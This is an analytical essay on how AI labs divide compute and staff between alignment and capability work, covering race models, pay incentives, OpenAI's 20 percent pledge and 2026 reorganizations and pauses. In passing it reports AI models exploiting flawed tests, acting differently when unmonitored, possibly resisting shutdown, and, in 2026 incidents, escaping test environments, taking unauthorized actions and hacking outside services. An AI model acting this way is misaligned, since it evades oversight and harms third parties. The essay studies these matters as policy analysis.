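Each change is defensible, since instruction training does align models, monitoring does make them safer, and a final training run is arguably closer to manufacturing than to research. Together the changes raise the lab's alignment share from 9 percent to well past the one third that Bengio and colleagues want, without changing how any chip is used. If a lab has promised a certain share, even honest managers will be inclined to settle doubtful cases in the way that keeps the promise.

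Outsiders would have trouble catching this. Total compute is fairly easy to verify, and Gan notes that cloud providers can also see whether a customer is training a model or running one. But training a model to be honest and training it to be persuasive can look the same from the data center. They differ in data and purpose, which only someone with access to the lab's records can check. This is one reason some proposals for a required share also call for auditors or for publication of the research.

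Labs could reduce the problem by reporting mixed work as its own category. The invented lab would report 50 chips of clear safety research and 60 of instruction training, and readers could see that the share lies between 9 and 20 percent. Labs should also keep their definitions fixed from one report to the next, or recalculate the old figures when they change them, because a trend under constant definitions would be informative even if the definitions were poor.

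### Ngo's objection to the distinction

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI over the past decade that the distinction between alignment and capability research has lost most of its meaning. He considers this a much more basic problem than how alignment work is counted. The researchers' plan, as he describes it, was to advance alignment "differentially", meaning by more than they advanced capabilities.

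This standard judges research by comparing its consequences with what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe that alternative, and there are many to choose from, so a researcher who wants to work on an exciting project can nearly always find a scenario in which it helps alignment more than capabilities. Ngo thinks money, prestige and the wish to matter made people inside AI companies favor such scenarios.

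Ngo's main evidence is the history of ChatGPT. Alignment researchers developed training from human feedback, and Ngo thinks a farsighted person trying only to maximize capabilities would have done little of that engineering work differently. Some of those researchers also worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, because they thought looking things up would make a model more honest. ChatGPT drew on both projects. Its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep alignment ahead of capabilities.

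Paul Christiano, who worked on human feedback at OpenAI, has defended that work in arguments that Ngo quotes. He argues that the spillover was small, because ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations. He also argues that holding the method back would have created an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that developers could later make all at once. In his view, people would then have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt when they caught up.

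We don't find the first defense very convincing. As Ngo points out, OpenAI's raters strongly preferred models trained with human feedback to much larger ones trained on examples. This suggests that the method mattered, though it doesn't prove that the public would have ignored a chatbot trained without it. The overhang argument could be right, but it illustrates Ngo's complaint, because it can justify speeding up almost any ingredient of AI progress as long as another will hold progress back later. Ngo observes that people have used similar arguments for algorithms, investment and public understanding in turn, which leaves fewer and fewer ingredients that could slow progress.

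A better reply accepts much of the history but maintains that alignment research is still distinct from capabilities research. Spillover varies in degree, and Ngo discusses some of the cases where it was largest. Labs learn much less about building stronger models from testing whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it than they did from human feedback. Some spillover may even be necessary, since companies are more likely to adopt an alignment method if it makes their models more useful. Ngo himself still considers some research promising for alignment, and favors using a better theoretical understanding of intelligence to align neural networks.

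This reply works better for describing a budget than for judging its effects. An accountant can often tell from a lab's records what question an experiment was meant to answer, without guessing what would have happened otherwise. But Ngo is right that a label can't show whether the experiment made the world safer. How far his objection weakens the 6 percent figure depends on what Anthropic's safety teams were running that week. The objection has little force if they were mostly running tests and interpretability work, but if they were mostly trying new ways of training models to be helpful, a large part of the 6 percent could just as well count as capability research.

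## Why companies and their teams resist moving resources

A lab's executives could agree on what counts as alignment work and that it deserves more compute, but still not reassign any chips, most obviously because of competition. A lab that takes chips away from capability research will probably release its next model later, and a rival may win its customers in the meantime. Teams inside the lab also have reasons to keep their resources, and some of those reasons would remain even if the lab had no rivals.

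### A race between two labs

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. The winner expects an enormous prize, while a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one caused it.

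In an invented game, two labs each choose to be careful or fast, and the first to reach AGI wins $100 billion. Labs that make the same choice have an even chance of winning, but a fast lab beats a careful one 80 percent of the time. The winner's system has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the winner was fast and a 10 percent chance if it was careful. A catastrophe destroys the prize and each lab's existing business, worth $50 billion.

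| Lab A's choice | A's expected payoff if B is careful | A's expected payoff if B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | $40 billion (10% risk of catastrophe) | $5 billion (26% risk) |
| Fast | $43 billion (26% risk) | $20 billion (30% risk) |

The $43 billion is a fast lab's expected net gain when it faces a careful one. The fast lab wins 80 percent of the time and avoids catastrophe in 70 percent of those wins, so its chance at the prize is worth $56 billion. The overall risk of catastrophe is 26 percent, so it loses $13 billion of its existing business on average.

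Lab A does better by going fast whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore go fast and expect $20 billion each, although they could expect $40 billion each at a third of the risk if both were careful. This is the equilibrium, because neither lab can do better by changing only its own choice. A planner who cared only about the two companies would make both of them careful, and one who cared about everyone would have a stronger reason to do so. If a catastrophe cost the rest of the world $1 trillion, the extra 20 percentage points of risk would cost outsiders an expected $200 billion, compared with a combined $40 billion for the labs.

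Labs can keep racing even when they expect to lose by it. Suppose each lab's existing business is worth $150 billion. If both labs move fast, each expects to lose $10 billion. A lab that quits expects to lose $15 billion, even if its rival becomes careful once it is alone, because the rival could still cause a catastrophe that harms them both. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that above a critical number of competitors, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that firms may as well take part and hope to win, since a catastrophe would affect them anyway.

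With the larger stakes, a lab that credibly committed to being careful could also get its rival to be careful. When $150 billion is at risk, a lab facing a careful rival expects $30 billion from being careful and only $17 billion from going fast. The rival would instead go fast and take advantage of the commitment if $50 billion were at risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that credible commitments can sometimes make every firm better off. That may be why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a rule that binds everyone removes the penalty for being careful.

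### How far the race models agree

In 2016, Armstrong and co-authors modeled firms that give up speed to meet a safety standard. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model and describes a quantity called enmity, which measures how bad a firm thinks a rival winning would be compared with a disaster. Enmity can also come from motives other than profit. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and a lab that believes this has a reason to race even if it doesn't care about money.

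Models differ on how the number of labs affects risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) find that when more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed and the risk rises. But Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that additional players make everyone less reckless, and that the main danger comes from having at least two. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the difference comes from the models' set-up. In the earlier model, disaster strikes once an unsafe activity passes an unknown threshold, whereas in the later one a fixed pool of resources moves from safety to speed. Together, the papers support the claim that rivalry is dangerous much better than they support any particular number of labs.

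Competition can also make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also hold back and let rivals do the risky experimenting. The second effect seems more plausible for a hospital software company than for a frontier lab that thinks a few weeks' lead is worth billions.

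*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives some reason to hope that firms could slow down without government intervention. In the paper's model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once capability gets ahead of safety. In one equilibrium, evenly matched firms both pause while capability is only moderately ahead, but race once it is too far ahead. If real labs behave like this, cooperation will be harder to start later. Always racing can also be an equilibrium, and in one version of the model this is true even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. So giving alignment researchers enough resources to nearly keep up would not by itself stop the race.

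### How strong the pressure might be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds up labs. The paper is separate from Gan's work on dividing compute but uses the same picture of AI progress. In its scenario, three labs move from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, they put half their compute into capability research, take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by AI Futures Project and doesn't present either as a forecast.

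If the labs could agree on one research share for all of them, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1 percent. This benchmark leaves out everyone else's losses, as well as the benefits to customers. It is also much more drastic than it sounds. In Gan's model, a lab that gives x percent of its compute to capability research takes T months, where

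2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent gives 2^(T/12) = 3.59, so T is 22.1 months, only four months later than with a 50 percent share. Delay is hard to achieve because compute doubles every six months, so a lab that slows down will soon have far more chips. Extending T to 69 months requires a research share of about 0.06 percent. The common rule is therefore close to a pause in capability research that lasts until the labs have far more compute than they started with.

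Gan then works out why the labs don't choose this individually. At full speed, one more month of delay would lower cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up over the whole period) by 8.3 percentage points. A lab that refuses the extra month must value speed at least that much. Impatience explains very little of this, because Gan assumes a lab discounts future money by 0.25 percent a month. Each of the three labs counts only a third of the hazard it adds, which triples the effect of impatience to 0.75 percent. The other 7.5 points or so must come from the fear that a rival will arrive first and take the prize.

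If the contest disappeared but labs still ignored the risk they impose on each other, over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule would close. Gan also removes the two forces in the opposite order. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap. That share falls to 44 percent if the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75.

These percentages are less informative than they look, because Gan never measures how strongly labs respond to rivals. He assumes labs choose to put half their compute into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to whatever value makes that choice rational. If executives race because they think the danger is small, this method would wrongly count their optimism as competitive pressure. It also fails when the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, because no strength of contest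 then makes the assumed choice rational.

What labs have done is better evidence. Altman's code red over ChatGPT is what we would expect from a lab in a race. Anthropic's decision to delay a training run without waiting for its rivals fits that pattern less well, but six weeks is too short to show much about what the company would do if it were losing customers.

In Gan's analysis, if every lab had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety research, five times the baseline, but could otherwise race as it liked, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. This is a large reduction, but the common rule achieves a much larger one. The gap depends on his assumption that extra safety compute brings quickly diminishing returns. Gan also expects little from a single lab slowing down, because its rivals would only partly match the slowdown.

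### When competition rewards safety

Competition may push companies towards safety for ordinary accidents. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to an AI model to several firms competing in one market. In his example, the firms are travel agencies, and an agency's reputation suffers if its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking.

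The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm can add safety training of its own before deciding how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's safety data and k is the firm's own. The term a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the penalty for imperfect training. The exponent β sets how quickly more data reduces accidents. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's general data suits a travel agency less well than the agency's own.

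Fewer accidents mean lower costs, so a safer firm can sell more. Some of those sales come from rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole, so competing firms invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. Tsoy's formulas imply that two firms with moderately similar products would each want 15 percent more safety data than is best for the industry, and ten such firms would each want twice as much as is best (with γ, Tsoy's measure of similarity, at 0.5 and β at 1). But competition also shrinks each firm's profits, so the amount a firm wants can still fall as more rivals enter.

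The provider has a different problem. Suppose it serves ten firms for a subscription fee, safety data costs everyone the same, ρ is 0.5, and the provider's bargaining power gets it half of any gain. Each firm wants the equivalent of 8 units of its own data. These are the provider's options:

| Provider's safety data | What it is worth to each firm | What each firm adds | Total added by the ten firms |
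|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 units (what the provider chooses) | 2.5 | 5.5 | 55 |
| 25 units (best for the industry) | 5 | 3 | 30 |

The provider could save its customers 25 units' worth by paying for another 18.75 units. But it would collect only half of that saving, 12.5 units' worth, in higher fees. That wouldn't cover the expense, so the provider doesn't buy the extra units. The customers would be willing to pay it more as a group, but they bargain separately.

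The chatbots are equally safe in both rows because the travel agencies make up the provider's shortfall, so the provider's underinvestment here wastes money without making anyone less safe. But customers can make up a shortfall only if they can see the fault and train it away. A travel agency can collect examples of bad advice about cancellations, but it has no practical way to find out whether the model has hidden aims.

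Tsoy's results differ so much from those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues mainly because the two models differ on who is harmed when something goes wrong. In Tsoy's model, an accident hurts the firm whose chatbot caused it, so competition gives firms a reason to be careful. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of a race to AGI, a catastrophe hurts everybody, so even a careful lab is exposed to the risk its rivals create. Tsoy also includes no prize for arriving first and assumes that extra safety training never makes a chatbot less useful, whereas firms in the race model have to give up speed for safety. He excludes catastrophic risks. Both models can therefore be right about the same company, which may spend generously on stopping its chatbot from giving bad advice but too little on finding out whether the chatbot would resist being switched off.

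Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes a similar distinction based on the economics of liability. Market forces give companies a reason to prevent accidents that harm their own customers, but much less reason to prevent catastrophes that mostly harm other people. Courts can't fully correct this, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. Trout adds that safety research has large upfront costs and that much of the benefit goes to others. If a lab spends $50 million on a better test for deception and publishes it, its rivals can use the test for free.

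### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can push companies to adopt responsible practices as well as to cut corners. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and rivals copy it because they would otherwise lose good people. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of a particular practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

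In the version of the invented game with $50 billion at risk, the incentives change if a careful lab attracts staff good enough to raise its chance of beating a fast rival from 20 to 30 percent. Going fast against a careful lab is then worth $37 billion, less than the $40 billion from being careful, so if both labs are careful, neither gains by switching. But against a fast rival, being careful is still worth only $15 billion, compared with $20 billion for going fast. A good reputation can therefore keep labs careful if they already are, but may not be enough to stop a race that has already begun.

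Amodei's evidence is his own experience. He doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them, and he has an interest in the conclusion because it justifies Anthropic's decision to compete at the frontier. His claim that careful companies attract some people is easy to believe, and Vallone's move from OpenAI to Anthropic may be an example. The effect on the company left behind is less clear. Its leaders may try harder to keep other safety researchers, but they have also lost someone who would have argued for safety in budget meetings.

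The spread of safety frameworks is probably the best public evidence for his view. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks within a year. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated them in 2025. Competition for talent may have helped, but governments were also pushing for frameworks, and 16 companies promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. We therefore can't tell from the timing which pressure mattered more.

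A framework is also much cheaper to copy than a large shift of compute. Job candidates can read a framework before accepting an offer, but they usually can't learn what share of the company's chips its alignment team gets. Amodei's mechanism is therefore likely to work better for published policies than for budgets. It might also work for budgets if labs published comparable figures, because researchers choosing between offers could then compare them.

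### Pay that favors what managers can measure

Competition gives executives a reason to refuse to shift resources. Employees may resist for more personal reasons, including how companies pay and promote them.

Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) considers a worker with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. The worker is assumed to care about total effort but not about how it is divided between the tasks. If the employer pays a fixed wage plus even a small bonus for measured results, the worker puts all their effort into the measured task, because an hour on the other task is just as tiring and pays nothing extra. With a fixed wage alone, the worker will still do a tolerable amount of work and is willing to divide it as the employer asks. An employer who needs both tasks done may therefore do best by paying no bonus, even though one task can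 be measured perfectly.

An engineer whose bonus depends on a model's score on a coding benchmark can lose money by paying attention to alignment, even if nobody has told them to ignore it. For example, the engineer might notice that the model passes some tests by exploiting a flaw in them. Investigating would take two weeks, and fixing the problem would lower the score.

Release dates can work in much the same way, because it is easier to see whether a team met its date than whether it tested the model thoroughly. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) reported in the Washington Post that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressed to rush the testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date in May 2024, and that the company compressed the tests into a single week. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. The reporting doesn't show that anyone's bonus or promotion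 depended on meeting the date.

Equity is a less precise incentive than a bonus. AI labs commonly pay staff partly in shares or similar stakes, but one researcher's choice of project hardly affects the value of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so equity alone shouldn't draw many people away from alignment work. It could, however, make them oppose a slowdown of the whole company. If a six-month pause cut the share price by 10 percent, an employee with $5 million in stock would lose $500,000. This is an inference from how equity works, and many of Anthropic's staff may well accept such a loss.

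There is little public information about how labs decide on promotions. Multitask theory suggests that alignment researchers would be at a disadvantage if managers promoted people mainly for visible results. A researcher who speeds up training by 10 percent can prove it, but if an alignment researcher spends a year looking for hidden aims in a model and finds none, the manager will have trouble telling whether the model is safe or the researcher missed something.

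Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving measurable tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, so that a bonus for the measurable work can't draw effort away from the rest. Labs with separate alignment teams already do something like this. Separation protects the alignment researchers' time, but it also means their team has to compete with other groups for computer chips.

### Lobbying for chips

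Teams that depend on someone else's decision will try to influence it. Milgrom and Roberts (1988), in *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, argue that this harms the organization even when everyone behaves sensibly. People spend time on persuasion that they could have spent on their work, and they choose what to tell the decision-maker to get the outcome they want. They lobby harder when the decision matters more to them and when the decision-maker has more freedom. A company can therefore gain by limiting its managers' discretion, even if a fixed rule sometimes produces a worse decision than a well-informed manager would.

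This theory fits compute well because compute is valuable, scarce and often controlled by a few executives. Even a senior researcher can lose a dispute with leaders, as Tworek did at OpenAI. The theory predicts that teams there would exaggerate what their projects will achieve, but Kahn's and Criddle's sources don't say whether they do.

Alignment teams seem likely to lobby for chips less effectively than capability teams do with the same effort. A capability team can show executives a small experiment and project the gain from a larger one. An alignment team often has to argue from a danger that hasn't materialized, to executives who know the team wants the chips. The team may be tempted to exaggerate the danger, which would make its next warning less credible.

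A minimum share for safety research would spare the team some of these arguments. According to Rao, Anthropic already sets a minimum share for model development, but that is the research easiest to justify commercially. A safety minimum would not end the lobbying, because teams would then argue over which projects count as safety research.

### Budgets that stay where they were

Companies can also fail to move resources even when no one is fighting over them. In *How to put your money where your strategy is*, Hall, Lovallo and Musters (2012) examined how more than 1,600 US companies divided capital among their business units between 1990 and 2005. The correlation between one year's allocation and the next was 0.92. For a third of the businesses it was 0.99, so their allocations were almost the same from year to year. The companies that moved the most capital earned total shareholder returns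 about 30 percent higher, on average, than those that moved the least. This doesn't prove that reallocation caused the higher returns, because well-run companies may both move more capital and earn higher returns.

The researchers also ran an exercise in which people allocated a company's capital using the same information about its markets. Some also saw the previous year's budget, and they tended to stay close to it even though a different allocation would have earned more. Those who didn't see it chose better. None of the participants had a division to defend, so office politics can't explain the difference.

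Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011) report in *Corporate Capital Allocation* that managers also lean towards giving each business unit an equal share, so how much a business receives depends on how the company is divided into units. They found signs of this in companies' accounts and reproduced it in experiments with experienced managers, who changed their allocations when the same businesses were grouped differently.

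If AI executives have the same habit, a lab's budget categories could greatly affect how much safety research receives. A manager who started from equal shares would initially give safety research 25 percent if it were a fourth category beside Rao's three, but less than 7 percent if it were one of five teams inside model development. Nobody has tested this at a frontier lab, and a manager would adjust either figure after hearing the arguments. But changing the categories would take little effort, and a safety team might gain more from having its own budget line than from more lobbying.

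Inertia is probably weaker at frontier labs than at the companies in these studies. Anthropic discusses its compute daily, and OpenAI reorganized much of its work around ChatGPT within months. Fast growth also makes it easier to change how a lab divides its resources. When executives have moved resources quickly to a threatened product but slowly to alignment, inertia is a poor excuse for the difference. Inertia could later help alignment, because managers tend to carry forward a safety budget that has survived a few rounds.

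## What companies promised to move and what they moved

Lab leaders can make a shift harder to back out of by announcing it in advance. OpenAI did this in July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team and promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced other shifts, mostly of staff and time, but have seldom said how large a share they were moving.

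### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully controlled a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that a shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Kahn's sources described the refused requests for extra chips, and all of them said that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to the promised 20 percent. The New Yorker later reported that the team got 1 to 2 percent.

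Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever's departure became public. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. After Leike left, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company.

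In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI disputed what the promise meant but not how much compute the team had received. It said it had always intended the 20 percent for safety work across the company and was still keeping the commitment.

OpenAI's 2023 wording gives this some support. The company called Superalignment its chief basic research bet, but also said it expected many teams to contribute. The change of subject from aligning superintelligent systems to AI safety in general is harder to accept, because OpenAI could then count tests of whether ChatGPT gives harmful answers, which it would have had to run anyway to sell the product.

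### A fifth of a fixed amount

OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount stayed the same while the company grew. Many people took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the promised fifth. It might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

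How much compute would go to alignment depends heavily on the reading. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and the total tripled every year, about as fast as Epoch AI finds the company's compute spending to be growing. The table gives the units that would go to alignment under each reading, with their share of that year's total in brackets.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 (100 units in total) | Year 2 (300) | Year 3 (900) | Year 4 (2,700) | Share of all four years' compute |
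|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 0.5% |
| 1% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 0.5% |
| 20% of each year's total | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 20% |

Even on the most generous reading, the actual wording promised only 2 percent of the compute OpenAI would use over the four years. The share would be less than 1 percent by the last year, when the models would be most capable. The real shares have probably fallen faster, because a dollar also buys more computing power each year.

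If the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent describes the team's first year, OpenAI fell far short of 20 percent a year and clearly short of 5 percent. It did not break the back-loaded version of the promise, under which most of the compute isn't due until the year ending in July 2027. The team that might have used that compute will have been gone for three years by then.

The pledge would be easy for the company as a whole to keep. If the lab in the table spent 3 percent of its compute on safety, broadly defined, it would use 27 units in the third year, more than the 20 units that the two less demanding readings require over all four years. In the fourth year it would use 81 units, more than the most demanding reading requires in total. So OpenAI may well have kept its promise, as it now interprets it, without ever favoring safety over anything else. A promise of this kind restricts a growing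 company mainly in the first year or two after it is made, which is when OpenAI was refusing the team's requests.

### Safety teams inside OpenAI's research organization

OpenAI argues that safety staff can influence decisions earlier if they work inside its research organization. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they would concentrate more on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future models safe. Kahn reported that they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". The argument has some force, because a researcher who works alongside the people training a model can point out in the second week that the training rewards cheating, when it is still easy to change. A separate team that gets the finished model a month before launch can only patch it or ask for a delay.

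OpenAI has reorganized its safety work several times since then. In 2024 it reassigned Aleksander Mądry, who had led its preparedness work on catastrophic risks (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). Early in 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team. Despite its name, that small team mostly explained OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, so disbanding it is weak evidence of any change in alignment research.

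OpenAI made a larger change in July 2026. Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in the job, and Saachi Jain became interim head. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

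OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about what then happened to the preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had shut the team down at the end of July. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the two sides describe much the same arrangement. Senior people inside existing teams are each responsible for a subject, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether this still amounts to a team.

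These reports don't show OpenAI moving people or chips away from safety in 2026, and the total may not have changed. The reorganization did change who assigns them. Glaese can transfer an engineer from model training to safety without negotiating with another vice president, and she can just as easily transfer one back when a training run is late. Previously, a head of safety could take that dispute to Chen, but now Glaese may settle it before Chen hears of it. Specialists who are each responsible for one subject may also miss a risk that crosses subjects, such as a model that uses its hacking ability to steal biological data.

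Two months after the merger, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its researchers had security concerns. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. So safety staff could still stop a launch while reporting to a research leader. But the company was under unusual pressure because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, so this one delay can't show what would happen in a quieter month.

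Integration also makes alignment staffing harder for outsiders to track. They could count the 25 people on Superalignment and see when the number fell to zero. If the same people work inside a dozen research teams, OpenAI can gradually move them to other work without disbanding a team.

### Anthropic's transfers of staff

In April 2026 Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The company also paused work on product features and set criteria it had to meet before the engineers went back, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026).

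Anthropic started the transfers three months before its July report of escapes from test environments. It disclosed them on 31 August along with its response to those incidents, and some coverage treats them as part of that response. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, lists them among the corrective measures.

This case comes closest to "shifting resources from non-critical projects". Anthropic decided that new features could wait and moved engineers from them to security rather than alignment. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the engineers as seconded, which means the move was temporary by design.

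Amodei's essay of 30 November describes a more extensive transfer. In the preceding months Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the first group came mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference. In pretraining a model learns from a very large body of text, and in reinforcement learning it practices tasks and gets rewards for success, so most of the people in those two teams were doing capability research. Some of the burden of moving inference staff falls on customers and on Anthropic's own use of Claude.

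Amodei's numbers are hard to judge without knowing how many people build models at Anthropic. Losing 100 of them is a serious cut if there are 1,000, but only about 3 percent if there are 3,000. In the second case, a fast-growing company could replace them within months, though replacing the senior leaders might take longer. The 100 are spread over four areas, so anywhere from a handful to nearly all of them could be going to alignment itself.

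The effect of moving staff also depends on whether chips move with them. Suppose 1,000 capability researchers at a lab share 500 chips and 300 safety researchers share 50. If 100 people move from capability to safety research and no chips are reallocated, each remaining capability researcher has 11 percent more compute, which makes up for part of the loss of staff, and each safety researcher has 25 percent less. Some of the newcomers would hardly be affected, since work such as tightening access controls needs few chips, but those who hoped to run large alignment experiments would wait longer for compute. Before the November transfers, Anthropic published an estimate that safety uses 6 percent of research compute. A second estimate, measured in the same way, would show whether compute had followed the staff.

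### What a six-week delay postpones

Amodei also wrote in his essay that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, or later if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on alignment and on protecting the model's weights. No incident had prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that catch misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

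In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei explains that he considers the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The estimate comes from AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress, in which AI speeds up AI research and users can test how policies change the dates of later milestones. The loss is small mostly because other research and development continues during the delay. Anthropic's researchers can still use today's models to write code, run smaller experiments and find better training methods, and the January run can use what they find. A 5 to 7 percent slowdown in research over six weeks would lose two or three days out of 42.

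A median also doesn't show the wide range of possible outcomes, and it depends on assumptions about how much AI already speeds up research. If large new models matter more to that research than the project assumes, the delay would mean more lost time.

If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic has also given up less than six weeks of its lead, because the research that keeps it ahead continues. The loss would be mainly commercial, since a model that starts training later will probably go on sale later. Investors don't seem to have minded. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, but one morning's trading is weak evidence about why people bought.

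The estimate measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not what people do with the extra time. A hundred transferred staff working for six weeks do about twelve years of one person's work. They would have done that work without a delay too, but some of it is worth more if it is done before training starts. Any protection that Anthropic finishes by January, for example, covers the weights from the first day of training. Finding a flaw in the training plan is also worth more before training starts if the flaw would be expensive to correct halfway through.

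Anthropic's third measure is to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that makes future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei calls this an experiment and wants legislation to require a much longer wait.

Lifland expects the fourteen-day wait to have a larger effect than the six-week training delay. If Anthropic kept up the practice for the whole period in which AI rapidly improves AI, he predicts that it would push back full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The training delay happens only once, while the wait applies to every important model and delays the use of each one to speed up work on the next.

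Lifland's longer delays depend on Anthropic continuing the experiment through the years when it would be most expensive. Waiting also doesn't move chips or people to alignment by itself. While a new model is barred from capability research, Anthropic could shift resources to alignment by having the model look for flaws in its own alignment, but it could also rent the model to customers or let the capability teams carry on with the previous one, which would shift nothing to alignment.

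### Where the chips went during OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI then concluded that Astra, an unreleased model it says was not involved, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold afterwards.

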